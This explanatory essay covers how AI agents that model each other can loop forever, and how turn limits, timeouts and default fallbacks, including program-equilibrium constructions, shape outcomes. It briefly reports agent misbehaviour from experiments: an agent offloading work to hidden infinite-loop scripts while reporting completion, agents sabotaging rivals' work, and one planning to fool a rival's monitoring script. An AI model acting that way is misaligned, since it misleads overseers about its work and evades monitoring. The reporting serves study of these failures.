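# Infinite regress, timeouts and fallbacks when AI agents model each other

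## How agents that model each other get stuck, and what stops them

An AI agent often has to act on a guess about what another agent will do. If agents A and B are each guessing about the other, A's decision depends on a model of B, which depends on a model of A, and so on in an infinite regress. Working software stops the regress with a limit and a fallback, which is the action the agent takes when it reaches the limit.

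Suppose two manufacturers buy the same valve from one supplier during a shortage, and each uses an agent to do its purchasing. Each agent can order what its factory needs, or order double to be safe. Before ordering, agent A tries to predict what B will do. B's order depends on what B expects from A, so A has to predict that too, while B goes through the same steps. The two agents could run all afternoon, and use up a fair amount of money on model calls, without placing an order. Now suppose both have a rule to stop predicting at five o'clock and order the usual amount. Both factories get their valves. If the rule were to order double, the supplier would run short and both buyers would pay more. The agents reason the same way until five o'clock under either rule, so the fallback determines the outcome.

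The valve buyers are hypothetical, but companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an experiment with agents on both sides of the market. For a week, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents haggled in ordinary language, with no human sign-off, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

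### Agents and harnesses

An agent here is a program built on a language model that takes actions or sends messages on someone's behalf. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such programs as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of things and adapting to the results. The model itself only produces text in response to text and then stops, so the code around it, called the harness, has to supply each new message. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Harnesses*, the harness builds each prompt, handles tool results and determines whether the agent continues or stops. In Project Deal, the harness was a loop in a Slack channel that picked agents at random and gave each a turn to post, bid or close.

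An agent's announcement that it has finished may have no effect, because the harness controls when it stops. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat accounts and lasting memory, and twenty researchers probed them for two weeks. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then responded to the next person who addressed it. It could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

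### Three kinds of loop

In nested simulation, A runs a copy of B to see what B does. B's program also runs a copy of A, so the copy of B starts a copy of A, which starts another copy of B. Theorists study this problem in program games, where players submit programs that can read or run one another. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the simplest case, in which each of two programs simulates the other and then copies its move. Neither program ever gets an answer, even on faster hardware, because every copy is waiting for a deeper one. With a third player, each copy may start two more, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this growth to a hydra. Nested simulation also requires extensive access to the other agent. If B is built on a language model, A would need its model weights, prompt and sampling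 settings, or something that behaves identically, to copy it.

An agent can form nested beliefs about another agent without having a copy of it. For example, A reasons about what B thinks A will do, and perhaps about what B thinks A thinks B will do. Game theorists have long known about this regress, and one way to cut it off is level-k reasoning, which assigns each player a fixed number of such steps. In a language model, the chain ends anyway when the model stops writing, so the agent is more likely to stop at an arbitrary depth and act on a poor guess than to hang.

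A conversation loop can run without any prediction at all: A's message triggers B's, and B's reply triggers A's. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) contains an unplanned one. A shopkeeper agent and the "CEO" agent set over it shared a Slack channel for business strategy, and staff sometimes woke to find that the two had exchanged messages all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". More aggressive prompting eventually cured the habit. (A prompt makes such a night less likely, but it puts no ceiling on the number of messages.)

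Conversation loops may be harder to start by accident than that story suggests. Shapira and colleagues investigated an apparent loop after an owner, alarmed that two agents kept answering each other, shut one of them down. They found that a user had been keeping the exchange alive by stepping in every few messages. The team then tried to produce a loop on purpose. When asked to watch its files until nothing changed, the agent Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. When asked to compare notes with a second agent, Flux, it exchanged messages for six minutes before Flux ended the conversation, having mistaken its own earlier messages for those of a twin. The team got a lasting loop only by explicitly telling both agents to answer every message with thoughts and a follow-up question. That loop ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read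 and write), roughly the length of a short novel.

Agents can also get stuck in a loop of actions instead of messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first about the others. Each agent's changes undid the others' work and set off countermeasures. The loop also came to involve nested beliefs, as when one agent planned to make its version report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring script would identify it as the rival's own. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled after the four hours allowed. Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to whether a model considers how others will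 react. If so, agents can stay in a loop by modelling each other too little as well as too much.

Today's deployed systems mostly contain the conversation kind of loop, and often just one agent, its tools and a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 92.5% said their agents served people rather than other software, and 68% said their agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The survey relied on the researchers' own networks, and the exact shares have probably changed since 2025. Still, in August 2026 Anthropic described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It said that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool with a defined input and output, but have trouble working as peers. A tool call can repeat forever, but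 it involves no regress, because the caller needs only the answer, not a model of whatever produced it.

There is little evidence that deployed agents run full simulations of each other, and the way companies connect their agents makes it unlikely. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support, lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the calling agent cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The caller can therefore imagine what the other agent might do, but cannot run it to find out. A capable model presumably forms nested beliefs whenever it reasons about another agent, though outsiders seldom see the text of that reasoning.

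### The prisoner's dilemma

The valve buyers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying when self-interested players cooperate. Without seeing the other's choice, each player either cooperates (orders the usual amount) or defects (orders double). The payoffs below are commonly used for this game. A's points come first, and more is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
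| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

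Two agents that could predict each other's moves might escape this, because each could in effect promise to cooperate only if the other does. But to keep that promise, each agent must first predict the other, which brings back the regress.

### The four parts of a cut-off

Any rule that ends the regress has to count something. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits among the bounds that agent software uses. A depth limit caps how many models can be nested inside one another, a turn limit caps messages or actions, and a timeout caps elapsed time. The right limit depends on the loop. Ash and Flux used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a daily spending cap loose enough for ordinary work would probably never have stopped them. A depth limit would not have stopped them either, because neither agent was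 running a copy of the other. A turn limit would have ended the exchange after however many turns the owner chose.

Timeouts have the opposite weakness, because they can cut off an agent that is working normally. A2A's standard call for sending a message does not return until the other agent finishes, fails or needs further input. Ghumare considers that sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, where the connection may time out first. The same call could also reproduce the valve buyers' standstill. If A calls B, B calls A back the same way before finishing, and A's answer depends on B's, both calls hang until a timeout expires.

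An agent that reaches a limit needs a fallback, and some limits don't supply one. When an agent exceeds its maximum turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a widely used toolkit, the software raises an error. Another piece of code, or a person, then has to turn that error into an action, such as ordering valves. The choice of fallback can determine the outcome, as it does for two agents that each copy whatever they predict the other will do. Suppose the harness lets A model B modelling A modelling B, then supplies a default action for the model at the bottom. If the default is to cooperate, the bottom model cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real A, which also cooperates. B's chain works the same way, so each side gets 3. If the default is to defect, the same agents at the same depth get 1 each.

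That calculation assumes that neither side exploits the rule, but a side that knows enough about the other may be able to. If B's owner learns that A gives up at five o'clock and orders the usual amount, B can stall until five and order double, which earns B 5 points and A 0. Kovarik and colleagues show that what agents know can also change which outcomes are equilibria. They imagine a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own encounter before they choose. If the simulated agents have no such device, agents who see a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to their choice, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. If the simulated agents also have the device, and it has a 1% chance of failing to run at each level, the chain averages 99 simulations and no agent can tell whether it is at the top. An agent that defects is then very likely a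 simulated one, and the agents above it will see the defection and can punish it. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but so do some arrangements in which one agent extorts the other.

Finally, the limit has to cover the whole loop. Hou and colleagues stress that a turn limit on one agent does not bound a larger cycle that keeps restarting that agent. If the valve buyers' conversation is capped at ten messages, but the harness opens a new conversation whenever the last one ended without an order, the total number of messages has no limit. Agents can also move work out of a limit's reach. In another attempt by Shapira and colleagues to cause a loop, Ash had to keep updating a file and checking whether it was out of date. Ash wrote two background scripts to do this, reported that the setup was complete, and stopped. Both scripts were infinite loops, but under a turn limit on Ash, the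 task would have looked short and successful.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs in game theory can establish what a stopping rule leads to if the agents are rational, but Kovarik and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict AI agents will be rational. Experiments test how language models behave, and they let researchers change the limit or the fallback while holding everything else fixed. However, the subjects are often copies of one model. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, though the company expects more variety outside the laboratory. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, need a rule for scoring an agent that gives no valid answer, so their code can show which defaults people write and how much a default changes a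 score. They are weaker evidence about how two companies' agents would treat each other. Software audits can cover many real projects. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 and confirmed 68 failures, including 14 chats between agents with no turn limit. Such an audit can find a path without an effective limit, but it does not measure how often running agents follow that path, and it misses exchanges whose lack of progress shows only in what the agents write.

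## Theory: programs that run each other before acting

Program games are simple enough that one can work out exactly what a limit or a fallback does. Each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code as input and then chooses the player's action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only their own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the economist Preston McAfee had already published the central example in 1984, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

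That example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program also avoids regress because it compares the two texts without running the other program.

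The texts have to match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such programs defect on each other if one has an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Caspar Oesterheld gave another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026). One player submits a program that cooperates if the two programs are equal and otherwise defects. The other submits a program that defects if the two differ and otherwise cooperates. The rules are equivalent, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. If the valve buyers relied on such a check, an overnight software update at one firm could end their cooperation.

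Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem for such programs. Any payoffs the players can reach are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. So both players always cooperate in one equilibrium, but in another, A always cooperates and B cooperates only 60% of the time. A then averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8, and A accepts this because any other program would earn A at most 1. Oesterheld told Filan of "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems, since they allow so many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

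### Copying under a depth limit

A program that runs its opponent responds to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The simplest version copies whatever the opponent does in the simulation. This works well if only one player uses it, because the other player does best by cooperating. If both use it, neither program ever finishes, and someone has to decide how to treat an unfinished run. Oesterheld suggests in a note using a default such as defection, while *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* leaves the payoffs undefined. In a tournament that Filan entered, the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long.

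Suppose instead that the platform running the programs allows a fixed number of nested simulations, and gives the last copy a default action when it tries to start another. As in the previous section, the copiers pass that action up unchanged, so both players get 3 if the default is to cooperate and 1 if it is to defect. Raising the limit makes the programs run longer without changing the action they choose.

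Defection by default is not even an equilibrium here. Either player could switch to a program that always cooperates, the other side's copier would simulate it and copy it, and both would get 3. (The other side would then gain by switching to a program that always defects, so things don't settle there either.)

Cooperation by default deters a program that simply defects, since the copier defects in return. But it is vulnerable to any program that can work out its own depth. If the platform reveals the depth, A's owner can submit a program that cooperates in simulations and defects in the real game, which earns A 5 and B 0. Hiding the depth may not be enough. Suppose B is a copier, and A runs B and does the opposite. With a depth limit of four and a default of cooperation, working up the two chains from the bottom shows that the real A defects while the real B cooperates. A fixed limit lets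 a program exploit its distance from the bottom of the chain even if it can't see its depth.

### A random stop

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the fixed limit with a random one. The resulting program, which he calls ε-grounded, has three steps:

1. With a small probability ε (the grounding probability), cooperate at once, without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program, with this program's code as its input.
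3. Return whatever the other program returned.

When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations. Eventually a copy cooperates at step 1, and each copy above it returns the same action, up to the original program. The copies still pass the default up unchanged, but it is now part of the program and does not depend on the platform. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A copy cannot infer how many simulations are above it, because the chain below it looks the same, on average, from every level.

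Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so a chain lasts 1/ε runs on average, counting the real program's own. If ε is 0.1, that is ten runs, nine of them simulations. Each player has a separate chain, so the pair needs about twenty runs in total. Both chains will end as long as at least one of the programs has a positive ε.

Suppose A submits a program that always defects, and the payoffs are the ones from the previous section. With probability ε, B cooperates without simulating A, and A gets 5. Otherwise B simulates A, which defects, so B defects too and A gets 1. A's average payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. A would have got 3 by cooperating, so always defecting is no better than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2.

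Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose A's program defects with a small probability q, drawing new random numbers each time it runs. B bases its action on a simulated run of A that is separate from the real one, so A and B seldom defect in the same game. A gains 2 points each time it defects (5 instead of 3). B copies defections at the rate (1 − ε)q, and A loses 3 points each time (0 instead of 3). For small q, A therefore benefits from defecting unless 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε is at most 1/3.

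For any q, A's exact average is 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q². If ε is at most 1/3, this is below 3 whenever q is above zero. The formula covers every program A could submit, including those that run their own simulations, because B's action depends only on how often A's program cooperates. If ε is 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns 3.02. This is slightly more than the 3 that A gets from always cooperating, so the two programs are no longer in equilibrium.

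Oesterheld's note gives a bound of 2/3 because it uses a payoff of 4 where the calculation above uses 5. Defecting then gains 1 point whatever the other player does, and randomising brings no extra advantage. The bound of 1/3 applies to the payoffs used here. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), in which language models play program games, uses the same payoffs.

A random chain can, however, exceed a platform's own limit on nested calls. Suppose a platform allows 20, counting the real program as the first. If ε is 0.1, a chain needs more than 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and in those cases the platform's default decides. A default of cooperation doesn't change the outcome, but with a default of defection, each player defects in 12% of games, both cooperate in only 77%, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.86. If the cap were ten calls, which is the average chain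 length, 35% of chains would exceed it.

| ε | Average runs per player | Payoff from always defecting | Chains that exceed a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 12% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.03% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.0001% |

A very small ε deters defection strongly in theory, but under a cap it leaves most decisions to the platform. A value near 1/3 almost avoids that problem but does worse against opponents who always defect. The ε-grounded program averages 1 − ε against them, which is about 0.67 at ε = 1/3 and 0.9 at ε = 0.1. It also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, where a more opportunistic program would defect and get 5. Filan thought this a pity. Oesterheld replied that it depends on who is likely to have written the other program, since a strategic author may submit a program that looks like a naive cooperator while other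 programs check how people treat it.

### Why a third player breaks it

With three players, a program that responds to both of the others has to simulate both. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, or 2 − 2ε new runs on average. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the expected number of runs ten levels down is about 357. The expected number of runs grows with each level whenever ε is below 1/2.

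Let h be the probability that the process ever halts, and suppose that each run cooperates at once with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the other players. Both simulations then have to halt, which happens with probability h². So h = 0.1 + 0.9h², which has the solutions 1 and 1/9. The smaller one applies, because the chance of halting is 0.1 with no simulations, 0.109 within one level and about 0.111 within two, and it approaches 1/9 without ever passing it. The process therefore halts only one time in nine, and the platform has to stop it in the other eight cases. Raising ε above 1/2 would solve this, but the programs would then act without simulating anyone more than half the time.

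Some games allow a workaround, in which each program simulates one other player at random and copies that player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* tests this on a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points instead. If one player defects at rate q, the others simulate either that player or each other, and each ends up defecting at rate q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The first player gains 1 point by defecting and loses 1 point for each copied defection, so defecting brings no net gain as long as ε is at most 1/3.

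The workaround depends on a punishment that hurts every player, so that nobody needs to know who defected first. The same paper describes a game in which player 1 can punish player 2 only by moving 3 points from player 2 to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by moving them the other way. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 started it or is retaliating against player 3, and punishing the wrong one would give 3 points to the player who defected first.

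### A shared random string

In the same paper, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer fix the three-player case by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. If the count is three, it simulates every player, including itself, at counts of two, one and zero by deleting the first one, two or three numbers from the list it passes on. A simulated program always has a lower count than the program that started it, so no branch can go on forever.

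Each count works like one round of a repeated game in which only the last round is real. A program at count three sees what everyone did in three earlier rounds, including who defected first, and can punish that player. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects in one round gains 2 points, then loses 2 in each later round if the other player never cooperates again. On average (1 − ε)/ε rounds follow, so the threat deters defection for ε up to 1/2.

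For any number of players, such programs can reach any payoffs that a coordinated group could reach, provided that ε is small enough and each player gets strictly more than they could secure under punishment. Programs that use different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond neatly to repeated games.

Plain recursion would make these programs very slow. At a count of nine, the average for ε = 0.1, each of three players would need 4⁹ = 262,144 program runs. Most of those runs are duplicates. There are only three distinct simulations at each earlier count, so a program that stores its results needs 27 simulations plus its own real run. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the process is certain to halt.

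The paper compares its programs to the joint simulation device from the previous section, which shows agents a simulation of their own encounter and may give the simulated agents the same device. With these programs, the players don't need a central machine, but they must agree on a source of random numbers and how to read it. Filan thought this would be hard because there are many public sources to choose from. The programs also have to punish anyone whose action depends on private random numbers, which is awkward if a player needs to pick a password, for example.

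Without shared randomness, some outcomes become impossible. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, they can force an even split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Shared randomness lets the pirates sustain full cooperation, because if one defects in a simulation, the other two see the same defection and both hire lawyers.

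Suppose the random numbers are private and pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two pirates detects a defection only in its own simulation, which is independent of the other's simulation and of pirate 1's actual move, so the two often fail to act together. They could punish pirate 1 by defecting too, but when several pirates defect, the two with the lowest numbers take 14 each. So pirate 1 still gets 14 from every defection and loses only when cooperating. Even under the best punishment, pirate 1 averages at least 10.66 gold pieces, which beats 10.

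The obstacle extends beyond the ε-grounded design. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that rely only on simulating one another cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, assuming that a program cannot be written to run forever in response to a player's action. They also show that private randomness is enough for the folk theorem to hold in some games, for payoffs that need no coordination. In these games, each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The game with the transferred points is of this type, and its players can all cooperate if ε is below 1/6. It is still not known which outcomes are possible in other games.

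### Searching for a proof

A program can also predict its opponent without running it, by looking for a mathematical proof about the opponent's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs of this kind that cooperate without needing identical code, and Critch put a limit on the search. Critch's FairBot checks every possible text of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

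Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, which requires a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on until both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, the result in mathematical logic that a proof system can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this by reasoning about their code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the programs find the proof. The original theorem does not account for proof length. Critch proved a version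 with a length limit, which allows programs that always halt to cooperate this way.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also considers the opposite program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If proofs are limited to ten characters, it can't find one even against a program that always defects, so it cooperates and its owner gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds the proof and defects. Two of these programs seem generous, but they defect against each other if their limits are high enough. Löb's theorem applies as before, except that it now proves mutual defection.

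| What each program does | Default at the limit | Two copies, very tight limit | Two copies, generous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a simulation | Cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Copies a simulation | Defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| Looks for a proof of cooperation | Defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Looks for a proof of defection | Cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |

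So programs that default to defection can still cooperate. A program that copies its opponent's action has only the result passed up from the bottom of the chain of simulations, whereas a proof can settle both programs' actions together, so the default is never used. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof-based programs, and two copies both take whichever action they try to prove.

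The default does matter when the two designs meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved an open problem by proving that, at every limit, the program with the defecting default defects and the one with the cooperating default cooperates. The argument swaps "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. This turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The program with the defecting default cooperates only after finding a valid proof of cooperation, so it can never be exploited. It therefore defects and gets 5, while its opponent cooperates and gets 0. The team checked this result and the rest of its framework in the proof-checking language Lean.

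A limit on proof length can also leave an outcome unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one specific program, and cooperates if the search fails. A FairBot-like opponent would cooperate with this program only if it could prove, within the same character limit, that the search fails. Whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, so nobody knows whether the FairBot-like opponent cooperates or defects.

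Oesterheld shows that an ε-grounded program and FairBot, which uses proof search, cooperate with each other, although both would defect against the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A more cautious proof-based design also requires evidence that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An ε-grounded program with ε = 0.1 does so only 90% of the time. If the cautious program requires 95%, it defects, and the ε-grounded program cooperates with it only 10% of the time. With a slightly smaller ε, the two would have cooperated.

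### Paying to simulate the other side

The regress arises only if both players can simulate each other. If only one can, the simulation ends without an imposed limit, though it may still use resources. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games with one-sided simulation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*.

A trust game illustrates how the cost of simulation affects play. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Without simulation, player 2 would keep everything, so player 1 sends nothing and they end up with $3 and $0. Suppose player 1 can pay 30 cents to see in advance what player 2 will do. If player 1 always paid, player 2 would always return $4 and the payment would be wasted, but if player 1 never paid, player 2 would go back to keeping everything. In equilibrium, player 1 pays for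 a simulation two times in three and otherwise sends the money without checking, and player 2 chooses to keep everything one time in ten.

Player 1 then averages $3.60 and player 2 averages $2, so both do better than before. If a simulation costs c dollars, player 2 is greedy with probability c/3 and player 1 averages 4 − 4c/3 dollars. When c is above 75 cents, player 1 is better off keeping the $3, and trade stops. The cost of simulating therefore determines whether the players cooperate, even though the game has no timeout or fallback.

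### What language models would have to provide

Everything so far assumes that a player can access the other's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that a prompt could count as the program, with the language model as the machine that runs it. Two companies could then exchange prompts and run them on a model that both can use. Oesterheld told Filan that a player might well know the other's prompt but not the model's weights, and so have only part of the information.

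Cooperation can break down when players have only partial information about each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise) are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A company that publishes its agent's prompt but can secretly alter the harness is in this position. Letting the other side test the agent helps only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real encounter. In the team's experiments with a fixed set of programs, giving each program more information about its opponent generally raised the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

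Language models also give varying answers. ε-grounding can tolerate this as long as a simulated run cooperates with the same probability as the real one. The trust game requires the simulation to match the real run, because player 1 pays to learn what player 2 will actually do. Shared randomness is stricter still, because a program has to pass chosen random numbers into its simulations. If the model's provider draws those numbers privately, the players face the pirates' problem again. Proofs are even harder to use, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

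Copying mistakes also add up. Suppose each agent in an ε-grounded chain has a 5% chance of returning the opposite of what it saw. With ε = 0.1, the agent at the top cooperates in only 76% of games, even though every chain starts from cooperation. With ε = 1/3, the chains are shorter, so it cooperates in 92%.

Each call also takes time and money. Ordinary programs can sometimes avoid most of this. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could recognise another ε-grounded program and work out that the chain must end in cooperation, without running any of it. This shortcut isn't available with a language model whose prompt merely tells it to consider the other side's likely move, so somebody has to pay for the runs. If one run of a purchasing agent took a minute and cost 20 cents, a chain with ε = 0.1 would average ten minutes and $2, and about one chain in a hundred would run past 44 minutes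 and $8.80. The valve buyers could easily afford that. In Project Deal, where the average sale was a little over $21, two chains of average length would have cost almost a fifth of the price.

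## Theory: beliefs about beliefs, cut off at a fixed depth

An agent that cannot run the other side's program can still reason about what the other side believes. Game theorists have studied infinitely nested beliefs since the economist John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. AI researchers usually cut the nesting off at a fixed depth, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes. At that depth, the agent must fall back on a prediction that doesn't depend on further beliefs.

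### What sits at the bottom

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) set out one such approach, the Recursive Modeling Method, in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*. An agent writes down its own payoffs for every combination of actions, then the other agent's payoffs as best it can, then the other agent's picture of its own payoffs, and so on until it runs out of knowledge. There it assumes that every available action is equally likely. If the other party may not be a rational agent at all, the agent predicts its behaviour from physics or from its design instead. (A piece of furniture will probably stay put.)

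Their example has two robots surveying a hazardous site. Observing from point 1 yields information worth 2, and observing from point 2 yields information worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one collects, but travel reduces only the traveler's own payoff. Robot 1 loses 1 by going to point 1 and 2 by going to point 2, and the reverse is true for robot 2. Trees stand between robot 2 and point 2, and robot 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that robot 2 can see past them. Robot 1 has no information about what robot 2 expects it to do, so its model ends with a robot 1 that acts at random. Given that, robot 2 would go to point 2 if it could see it, and would otherwise stay put. Robot 1 therefore expects a net payoff of 1.4 from going to point 1, 2 from going to point 2 and 0.4 from staying put, so it goes to point 2.

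The random guess makes no difference here because robot 2 probably can't see point 2, so robot 1 should go there whatever robot 2 expects. The guess would matter if robot 1 knew that robot 2 could see both points. With the random guess at the bottom, robot 2 goes to point 2, so robot 1 does best at point 1. If the bottom model instead has robot 1 going to point 2, robot 2 does better by avoiding that point, so robot 1 should go there.

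Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that an agent loses nothing by guessing randomly below the level where its knowledge runs out, because an infinite hierarchy would only go on listing every possibility there as equally likely. This defence doesn't cover an agent that stops early because it is short of time. Vidal and Durfee (1994) point out in *RMM's Solution Concept and the Equilibrium Point Solution* that stopping at a known last level is correct only if the agent has used all the levels of knowledge it has.

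A later framework deals with beliefs that change as the agents act. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of planning for an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. In the textbook example, opening one of two doors gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. Listening gives −1, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door still has a negative expected reward. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door has an expected reward of 6.7.

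*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds a second agent that can also listen or open doors. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger ends up behind a random one. In the paper's interactive POMDP, the state includes the other agent's possible beliefs and preferences as well as the tiger's position. The finitely nested version starts at level 0, where an agent treats the other as noise in the environment. If it assumes the other opens each door 10% of the time, the tiger may have moved between growls, so two growls leave it 95% sure instead of 97%. A level-1 agent works out what a level-0 agent would do, and can revise its prediction when it hears a door creak. A level-2 agent can model a level-1 agent, and so on. The chain can also end in a simpler model, in which the other agent picks each action with equal probability or follows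 a fixed habit that the modeling agent learns by watching.

The amount of computation rises quickly with depth. If the agent considers up to M models at each level, a problem nested l levels deep requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand.

Level-k reasoning is much simpler. A level-0 player follows some rule without thinking about anyone else, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. If a(k) is the action at level k and BR stands for "best reply to", then

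a(k) = BR(a(k−1)).

The recursion does not supply the starting action a(0), so researchers have to choose a default. They often use a random choice or whichever option stands out. In the simulated market of *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, the level-0 agents learn directly from experience and have no representation of other agents.

In cognitive hierarchy models, players at higher levels expect to face a mixture of players from all the lower levels. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong assume that step-0 players choose at random. A step-3 player makes the best reply to a mixture of players at steps 0, 1 and 2, whereas a level-3 player in a level-k model assumes that everyone else is at level 2.

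### Defaults that fade and defaults that alternate

In the game "guess two-thirds of the average", a group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, starts the reasoning at 50, which is both the average of random guesses and a number that stands out. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22, a level-3 player guesses 15, and the guesses continue towards 0. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

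The default matters less as agents reason more deeply. If it were 100, the guesses would be 67, 44 and 30. The gap between these and the original guesses shrinks by a third at each level, and after ten levels it is less than one point. A designer who expects agents to reason that deeply doesn't need to worry much about the default in this game.

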